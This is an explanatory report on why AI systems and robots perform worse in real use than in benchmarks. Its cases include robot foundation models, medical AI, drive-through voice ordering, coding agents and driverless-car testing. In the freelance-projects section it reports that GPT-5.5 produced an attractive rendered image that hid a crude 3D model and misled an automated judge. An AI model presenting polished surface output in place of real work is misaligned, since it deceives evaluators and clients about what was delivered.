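| Object layout | 69% | 69% | 78% | 82% |

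Moving the camera reduces performance so much because a model can learn to link a place in the image directly to a place on the table. If a camera one metre from a cup turns by five degrees, the cup shifts in the image by the equivalent of almost 9 cm, and a robot that still uses the old link reaches that far to one side. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. One version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 56% with a wrist camera and 10% without one.

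Some of the changes were large, with cameras up to twice as far from the scene, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. A factory can avoid most of these changes by bolting its camera in place, though someone may still knock it by a few degrees.

The varied training added more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations that included such changes. This nearly solved the camera problem but barely helped with new starting poses. The same software generated the training and test variations, so the camera result shows that more data works when it covers the changes a robot will meet. It is much weaker evidence about changes nobody thought to generate.

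A new site also usually changes several things at once, and together they do more harm than their separate effects would predict. If new lighting alone cuts a robot's success rate to 80% of normal and a moved camera alone cuts it to 60%, the two together should cut it to 48%, assuming their effects are independent. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, success rates were consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

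Scores on this benchmark have since risen. The best existing model in Fei and colleagues' comparison scored 70% overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a model with no extra training on the variants, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 88%. But camera changes still lowered the *ΔWAM* model's success rate to 61%, and they lowered the rate for the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) from 89% to 10%.

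Newer benchmarks add faults that a working robot develops over time. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the equipment, including the camera mounting, how strongly the motors responded, the table height and the gripper pads. The average success rate across nine models fell from 93% to 77% with medium changes and to 51% with the largest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged, much as training image classifiers on one kind of blur had not helped them with another.

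*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models 93,800 times with 22 kinds of disturbance. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Partly blocking the camera did the most damage, cutting success to a third of its normal rate on average, while delaying commands cut it to about half. Two models that both scored 95% on the unchanged tasks scored 57% and 50% on the disturbed ones, so a buyer could not have used the ordinary test to choose between them.

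These benchmarks test models trained on LIBERO's few scenes, whereas a company would normally adapt a model to its own site. The benchmarks are therefore better for identifying which changes cause failures than for predicting the failure rate in a real building.

### Toyota's blind trials

To measure what pretraining adds, the Toyota team compared finetuned copies of its pretrained model with single-task policies trained from scratch, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the evaluators did not know which policy was in control. They tested the policies in random order and used a reference picture to set up the same scene for each one. Each policy had 50 trials per real task in each set of conditions, so chance could move a success rate near 50% by about 14 points either way.

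The finetuned policies did better overall than policies trained from scratch, and their advantage grew when conditions changed. Of the 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pretraining, they were clearly better on three under ordinary conditions and on ten with new lighting, textures and camera positions, although success fell on most tasks under the new conditions. They also needed fewer demonstrations. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a policy finetuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than one trained from scratch on all of them.

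Without finetuning, the pretrained model was never clearly better than a single-task policy on a real robot, and it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons, even though it had seen those tasks in training. A customer with a new job for the robot would still have to record demonstrations of that job. Even after finetuning, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

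The team chose tasks that policies would complete about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that rate. It also avoided changes that would have made most trials fail. The results are good evidence that pretraining helps, but they do not predict how often a finished product would succeed. The team found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. A smaller rerun in simulation suggested that the corrected model performs slightly better under changed conditions, so the error probably made pretraining look less useful than it is.

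### New homes and outside judges

Physical Intelligence has gone furthest in testing robots in places absent from their training data. According to Rivière and Denain, the company trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and then had it tidy bedrooms in new ones. Its performance approached that of a model trained directly in the test homes. This comparison separates the difficulty of the task from the unfamiliarity of the home, and it suggests that training on about 100 homes was enough to remove much of the problem of unfamiliarity. But the robot often failed on its first try. The company also claims that a later model, π0.6, can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

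Robots face new conditions daily within a single kitchen, as well as when they enter a new home. The dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty, and food may be dried or fresh. Rivière and Denain note that nobody has tested how kitchen robots' performance differs between these conditions.

Outside evaluators can test a robot in scenes its maker did not choose. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions make more than 600 paired comparisons of seven policies on real robots, without fixing the tasks or the surroundings. They found that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that paired comparisons reduce the number of expensive trials and that outside contributions make it harder to tune a policy to the test.

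It Can Think reports that some teams volunteered as judges in such a contest but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, which could bias the ranking if they dropped the ones their own policy was losing. A ranking also doesn't show whether any policy is ready for work, since a policy that succeeds 20% of the time ranks above one that succeeds 10% of the time even though neither is much use to a customer.

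### Robots at work

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them for customers.

| Class | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied goods in warehouses, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food, carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
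| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Most tasks in the top two classes consist mainly of moving from place to place. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The exception in these classes is warehouse picking, which is done by purpose-built systems like Amazon's. Most tasks for which makers use foundation models are in the lower three classes.

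Parcel sorting illustrates the gap between a good demonstration film and a working deployment. In Figure's uncut hour-long film, a humanoid robot turns parcels so that a scanner can read them, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and it did not have to handle new types of parcel. At 95% accuracy and the speed of Figure's later livestream, someone would have to correct about 62 parcels an hour.

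The strongest commercial evidence comes from DYNA Robotics. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and succeeded 99.4% of the time, which means about five failures. The robot took around 100 seconds per napkin. Its stated speed was 60% of a person's, which implies that a person takes about a minute per napkin, and that seems slow. In paid work, the company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

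A 1% rejection rate means about 2,000 badly folded towels, but a laundry can refold them at little cost. The towels are also nearly identical. Rivière and Denain still place laundry in the laboratory class because no robot folds the full range of ordinary clothing commercially. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

This variation makes a single failure rate for household robots hard to interpret. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, but any such average depends on the mix of chores tested.

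Humanoid robots have reached warehouses and factories, mostly with one narrow job each. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, a market-research page, reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. At one crate a minute, this would take a single robot about 208 eight-hour shifts, which amounts to sustained work. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* describes Figure's robots on assembly lines and UBTECH's Walker S2 carrying loads on production lines. Rivière and Denain add that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability.

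These accounts leave out how often people had to step in. Loki Robotics is more open about this. It says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and that a person had to steer them remotely in many unusual situations. The robots did useful work, but with a staffing cost that might grow with the number of buildings.

Even a high success rate may not make a robot worth buying. In *From Pixels to Shelf*, Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025) report that their shelf-stocking robot succeeded in 98% of 724 attempts in a mock supermarket. The robot used conventional planning software and small printed markers on the shelves instead of a robot foundation model. They conclude that human workers still do better on performance and cost.

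### Will more data make robots reliable?

In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues attribute the limited transfer of models like Toyota's to robot data that covers too few situations. Researchers disagree about whether more data will fix this as quickly as more text improved language models.

Toyota's trials partly support the optimists. Pretraining on more tasks steadily increased how much of each unfamiliar task the finetuned robots completed. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household chores, expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensing, after training on more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated"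 what cameras and simple grippers could do.

That is strong evidence that such tasks are possible without touch, but it does little to show that cameras are enough for dependable work, because Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success on Holson's challenges at about 52%. Force sensors don't guarantee success either, since Amazon's stowing robot had them and still dropped items.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can collect enough of the right data. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that videos of people do not reveal their detailed motions, and that recovering three dimensions from two-dimensional video is very hard. NVIDIA partly addressed his objection in *EgoScale* (2026) by training a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with the actions labelled. The company claims that transfer to robot hands improves with more data.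 But ordinary video, even with labels, does not record how hard a finger presses.

Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem". Digit's contract is consistent with Brooks's forecast, since carrying crates takes little dexterity and a paid contract may not be profitable. DYNA's work with towels is also consistent with it, because Brooks was writing about humanoids, but that work suggests that other robots can do paid work with soft objects much sooner.

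Language models might supply some of the missing knowledge by supervising a robot's policy. Anthropic found that even the best supervisors made the combined system perform slightly worse than the policy alone, but the strongest language models helped on tasks the policy could not do by itself.

The present evidence supports the optimists on transfer more than on reliability, because improving from 95% to 99.9% may take far more data than reaching 95% did. Suppose, hypothetically, that the failure rate falls with the amount of data N according to

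failure rate = c · N^(−α)

and that a robot trained on 1,700 hours fails 5% of the time. Reducing failures to 0.1% means dividing them by 50. If α is 0.5, this takes 2,500 times as much data, or 4.25 million hours. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record that in about seven months. If α is 0.25, it takes 6.25 million times as much data, and the same fleet would need more than 1,400 years. Nobody has measured α for failures this rare in ordinary workplaces.

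The calculation also assumes that each new hour of data is as varied as the earlier ones. Robots in commercial laundries mostly collect more data on handling towels, which will make them better at that task. Data on crowded kitchens and unfamiliar appliances has to come from robots working in homes, and companies may have to pay for it long before the robots are reliable enough to earn money there.

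## Where else has the same pattern appeared?

Researchers have tested AI systems in medicine, restaurants and office work, then checked how they did with real users, at real sites or with the people who would have to accept the work. When a system did worse in the second check, the cause was usually a change in the inputs, a change in who used the system and how, or a first test that had measured the wrong thing. Two of the medical systems did about as well in the field as in their tests.

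### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't found early. Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab* reports that Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its 4.5 million diabetes patients each year but had only 200 retinal specialists. If the specialists had done all the screening, each would have had to screen more than 50 patients every working day.

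*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's model for grading retinal photographs on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. Models of this kind had already exceeded 90% in both sensitivity, the share of diseased patients they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear. But the Thai test included only "gradable" photographs, those clear enough to assess, so it didn't measure how often a clinic could take a usable one. If a model correctly grades 95% of usable photographs, but one photograph in five is unusable, only 76% of patients get a correct answer.

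Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system to screen eye photographs. The system rejected photographs taken in poor light, and slow internet connections delayed results. Nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves and sent them to an ophthalmologist. Now they also had to deal with the system's recommendation or rejection during the visit. Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but a patient with healthy eyes may then have to travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

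A larger trial in Thai primary care gave a much better result. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues analysed 7,651 patients and found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every photograph as a precaution. The trial ended in March 2020, a month before Beede and colleagues published, so its success can't be due to fixes prompted by their paper.

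The two findings are compatible, since a model can read photographs accurately in clinics that struggle to take them. In the trial, 31.5% of patients got a referral, some because of disease and others because of ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The model was as accurate as it had been in the laboratory, but a health service also has to plan for those referrals.

### Predicting sepsis in hospital

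Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

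*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests why Epic's own tests had looked better. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic had checked it against labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and it transferred poorly between hospitals. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's judgement, as the skin-cancer classifier did with surgical ink. An alert that depends on the antibiotic order also comes too late to prompt that order.

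Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these faults and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, and measured AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did about as well in this study as in Epic's own tests, and at two sites it did better.

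The patients at those two sites may have been easier to classify. The median visit there lasted about five hours, compared with 22 and 30 hours at the others, so many of the patients were probably not very ill. It is easier to tell a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient.

A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases also flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients, about 41 had sepsis. The model caught 25 of them, missed 16, and flagged 163 patients without sepsis. Staff would have to check nearly eight patients for each case found, compared with four or five at the other three sites. With the first version, they would have to check between seven and 14.

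The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff would face 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. When the model was right, it typically crossed the alert threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. That lead time could be valuable if staff still pay attention to the alerts.

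A hospital can't safely copy another's settings either. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the accuracy figures don't cover some of the fastest cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

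### Medical chatbots and the public

The sepsis model takes its inputs from hospital records, whereas a medical chatbot depends on what a worried person decides to type. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read descriptions of an illness, written as though it were their own. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would have used at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

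| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the people with chatbots, but was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

Much of the loss came before the chatbots had enough information. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

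The rest of the loss came afterwards, when users left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots were sometimes at fault too. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

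The usual tests would not have predicted this. The models typically passed medical exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results did not predict which illnesses real people would find difficult.

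Newer models would probably do better on the exam questions and on choosing care. They have little room to improve at naming conditions from a full description, because the 2024 models already reached 95%. They could still help more by asking about missing symptoms or by making one clear recommendation, but only a trial with people can show whether they do. The participants in this trial were not ill. A real patient knows the symptoms firsthand, which should help, but may be frightened or in a hurry.

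Doctors can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

### Ordering at the drive-through

Restaurants face a milder version of the same problem, since a customer can change an order halfway through a sentence. Omilia, which supplies Taco Bell's ordering system, says the difficulties include road noise, regional accents, complicated changes to orders, and menus that vary by shop and by day. A test with clear recordings and a fixed menu would miss most of these.

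McDonald's tried automated ordering with IBM and ended the trial in 2024. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* (2026) reports that McDonald's removed the system from more than 100 restaurants after its failures spread online, and has since introduced a new one called Archy. Taco Bell was embarrassed in August 2025 when a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water. Restaurant records probably contain no such order, but a simple limit on quantities would stop it.

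Taco Bell carried on using voice ordering. *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 900 of the chain's restaurants now use it and that the chain plans to pass 1,500 by the end of the year. Sales at those restaurants have risen by about 1.5%, and Taco Bell's parent company reports a 6% rise in drive-through satisfaction. This is reasonable evidence that the system is good enough to keep, though the figures come largely from the company and don't show how often the software gets an order right.

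Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, provide a more direct measure. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that AI completed only 40% of the orders the shoppers observed at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without an employee stepping in, though that was double the previous year's rate.

The range of uncommon requests helps to explain why. Keefner (2026) reports in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru* that the fried-chicken chain Bojangles added about 550 menu entries in its first month of automated ordering to cover what customers asked for. Software that transcribes every word correctly still fails if the till has no entry for the request. Published success rates for the Bojangles system are around 98%, but Keefner warns that these are the companies' own figures and may not measure orders completed without staff. As with warehouse picking, a high success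 rate can include many orders that a person finished.

### Code that passes its tests

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on a computer, have a different problem with code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automated tests to check whether an agent's fix makes the program behave correctly. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts working.

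In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review the agents' fixes. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models had each attempted 95 problems, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) had passed the automated tests.

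Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average. That leaves about 32% of attempts acceptable, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed.

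The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 fixes, and chance could move the 68% by about 13 points either way. Even if the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be around 16 points. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. An earlier METR study also compared test results with human review, using one model on 18 much larger tasks, but METR's own staff did the reviewing.

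METR does not claim that the agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Automated tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a test written to check one fix can reject other valid ones. METR found this in only one of 27 problems it checked, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in six.

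### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole projects rather than small pieces of a job, such as a single code fix. Freelancers had already completed each project for money. The 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations and data analysis (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

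When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Of the failures, 46% involved amateurish work and 36% incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. Others had corrupt files, or drawings in which a house changed shape between views.

Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from better use of the models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent now criticises the work so that the first can revise it. A paying customer could use the models in the same way.

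The centre also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. It adjusted the judge until the success rate it gave earlier models matched the human evaluators', then applied it to two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can track progress even though its absolute scores are misleading.

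The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken freelancers longer, unlike in coding, where longer tasks are harder for agents. An agent may finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, and still be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

A high score on this benchmark would not show that agents can do a freelancer's whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The projects also exclude work that requires talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer finds out what the client wants.

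In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on regular work at their own research organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the marks on a scoring guide. This figure is not directly comparable with the 15.8%, because an agent that meets 65% of the requirements on every project might never produce work that a client would accept.

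### Sorting the cases by cause

The table leaves out drive-through ordering, because the figures above all come from use and give no earlier test to compare them with.

| Case | Result in the test | Result with real sites, users or reviewers | Main cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Specialist-level accuracy on usable photographs | Rejected photographs and delays in eleven clinics; 94.7% accuracy in a larger trial | Changed inputs and working practice |
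| Epic sepsis model, first version | Better in Epic's tests than outside | AUC of 0.47 to 0.83 | A test that measured the wrong thing, and changed inputs |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 | AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 | No clear gap in AUC |
| Chatbots naming conditions | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | Changed users |
| Fixes to code | 56% | About 32%, adjusted | A test that measured the wrong thing |
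| Opus 4.8 on freelance projects | 18.8% (automated judge) | 8.3% (human evaluators) | A test that measured the wrong thing |

Strictly speaking, a failure counts as distribution shift only when the inputs have changed. Examples include dim photographs in Thai clinics, unexpected requests at a drive-through, and chest X-rays from a hospital where the side markers no longer match the diagnosis. More varied data can help in all three cases.

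Changes in users and working practice can make a system less effective even if the model's answers stay the same. A slow connection in a clinic delays a correct grade, and a chatbot user can leave a correct suggestion out of the final answer. The chatbot trial also included some distribution shift, because users sent incomplete messages instead of the full descriptions that the models had received in the test. But retraining the models on incomplete messages would not by itself have made people choose better from the suggestions.

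When a test measures the wrong thing, the gap can appear even if the inputs and users stay the same. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the same code that had passed the automated tests. More training data would not close that gap unless developers also changed what they reward, for instance by scoring readability or asking maintainers to grade the work.

These cases can't show how often AI systems disappoint in use, because researchers and journalists have more reason to investigate a system that seems to be failing. The larger Thai trial and the second sepsis model show that a system can perform as well in the field as in the laboratory, but both had advantages that a new product may lack. Google had tested its model on photographs from the same national programme, and each hospital had tuned the sepsis model on its own patients before switching it on.

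## How is robustness tested before release?

Serious crashes are too rare for ordinary road testing to prove a driverless car safe before release, so developers also create dangerous situations in simulation and on closed tracks. Robot makers can tolerate more failures, so they can rely more on repeated trials of the real machine.

### Staged emergencies and the attentive driver

A scenario test puts the system into a specified situation, such as another car running a red light, and records what it does. Because some crashes are unavoidable, the pass mark can't be "no crash". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo instead compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger.

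The model's reaction times come from data on human drivers, and it reacts faster when a danger appears abruptly than when it builds up slowly. The simulation runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a person would have to choose one. Nobody drives this well all the time, because everyone looks away occasionally. Waymo's researchers also put the model into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, where it replaced a driver who was responding to someone else's mistake. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

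Waymo draws its test scenarios from crash records, video of near misses and its own driving. Before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers compared those places with the Phoenix suburbs where it already operated. Its test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The engineers added scenarios in which a person breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

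The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and likely serious injuries, so a good result with cars could not make up for a bad one with pedestrians. Waymo reports that the software passed but gives no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

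The company also checked the scenarios against road tests. It reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision without the takeover. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. They added the missing cases, but further road tests would presumably have revealed others.

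This method tests only how the car responds to other people's surprising actions when its own equipment works. It would not have caught Waymo's failures with school buses, because a car that drives past a stopped bus usually hits nothing. It may also miss a car that approaches too fast. In one release, changing how early the car braked also changed when the model driver reacted, which suggests that the model starts from the car's own approach. If so, when the car drives too fast past a school, the model driver it has to outperform is also going too fast.

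### Searching for failures in simulation

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls conditions such as the movements of other cars or the noise in a sensor. It receives a reward when the car under test crashes and a penalty for unlikely events. Over many runs, it learns to find plausible events that lead to a crash, rather than improbable ones such as ten drivers swerving at once.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a related search that rewarded only crashes. Every tenth of a second, a neural network chose one of 33 actions for each of the eight vehicles nearest a simulated driverless car. In one crash it found, a vehicle cut in ahead of the car while two others closed the gaps beside and behind it. Ordinary trial-and-error learning had made no progress because 99.3% of the recorded moments contained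 no danger to learn from. The search worked once the researchers discarded those moments.

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen on the road. It also finds different failures in each software version, which makes versions hard to compare. Kusano and colleagues therefore compare releases on a fixed set of scenarios and leave the search for unknown failures to other methods.

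Importance sampling can estimate the frequency. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. If the tester draws n situations from q, then

crash probability ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes in situation xᵢ and 0 if it does not.

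Suppose a vehicle cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips and adds a cut-in to half of them. About 50 end in a crash. The tester weights each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or again one per 100,000 trips.

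Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes with either method. Observing that many takes about three million ordinary trips, but fewer than 600 trips in the altered simulation.

The method depends on the choice of sampling distribution q. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a common approach, which concentrates the samples around the most likely dangerous cases and tries to include every separate type. The formula cannot correct for a type that the tester leaves out. Suppose a simulation without falling cargo gives a crash rate of one in 100,000 trips. If cargo falls from a truck on one trip in 50,000 and the car crashes half the time, the true rate is twice that, but the simulated result looks just as precise.

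Feng and colleagues trained a network to choose when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous move and which move it should make. In their basic highway test, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in simulated ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the rates for separate types of crash. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

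| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

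On the tracks, a real car responded to virtual traffic that the researchers fed into its software. The figure of 25 million ordinary tests must be a calculation, since nobody drove them. The simulated results are strong evidence that the method needs much less computing and still gives an accurate crash rate for the simulator. But the researchers mainly varied the traffic and the shape of the road, and a crash rate in a simulator may differ from one on real roads. Testing how the car handles weather, road works and police officers directing traffic would require separate data for each.

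### Do simulated failures match real ones?

Learned simulators use models trained on recorded driving, instead of rules written for each simulated driver, to make simulated road users behave more like real ones. By 2025 and 2026, developers were also using generative models to produce camera images of scenes that no car had recorded. This makes it cheaper to test how the software handles a flood or a fire, but the simulator can also get rare events wrong. A model trained on very few examples of trucks being towed backwards might show one moving in the direction it faces. Software that made a similar mistake, as Waymo's did in Phoenix, would then pass the test.

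The most useful published check is an older one by Waymo. Before starting each new driverless service, the company repeated about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and found that it did. They also required the simulated car to be at least as far forward as the real one in most runs, so that the simulation would not overstate how well the car brakes.

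These are sensible safeguards against a simulator that underestimates failures. But the collision check compares only totals, so a simulator could pass while predicting collisions in the wrong scenarios. The check also leaves out crashes with other vehicles, which are too dangerous to stage this way. A stronger check would compare the simulator's predictions, recorded before a release, with the failures that follow on public roads. Neither Waymo's paper nor Feng and colleagues' study did this.

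### Silent running, closed tracks and safety drivers

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new software receives a car's live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but a person or an older version does the driving. Engineers then review the cases where the two disagreed. If the driver waited at a junction and the software would have gone, one of them may have missed something. This method can test the software in a lot of ordinary traffic without adding risk.

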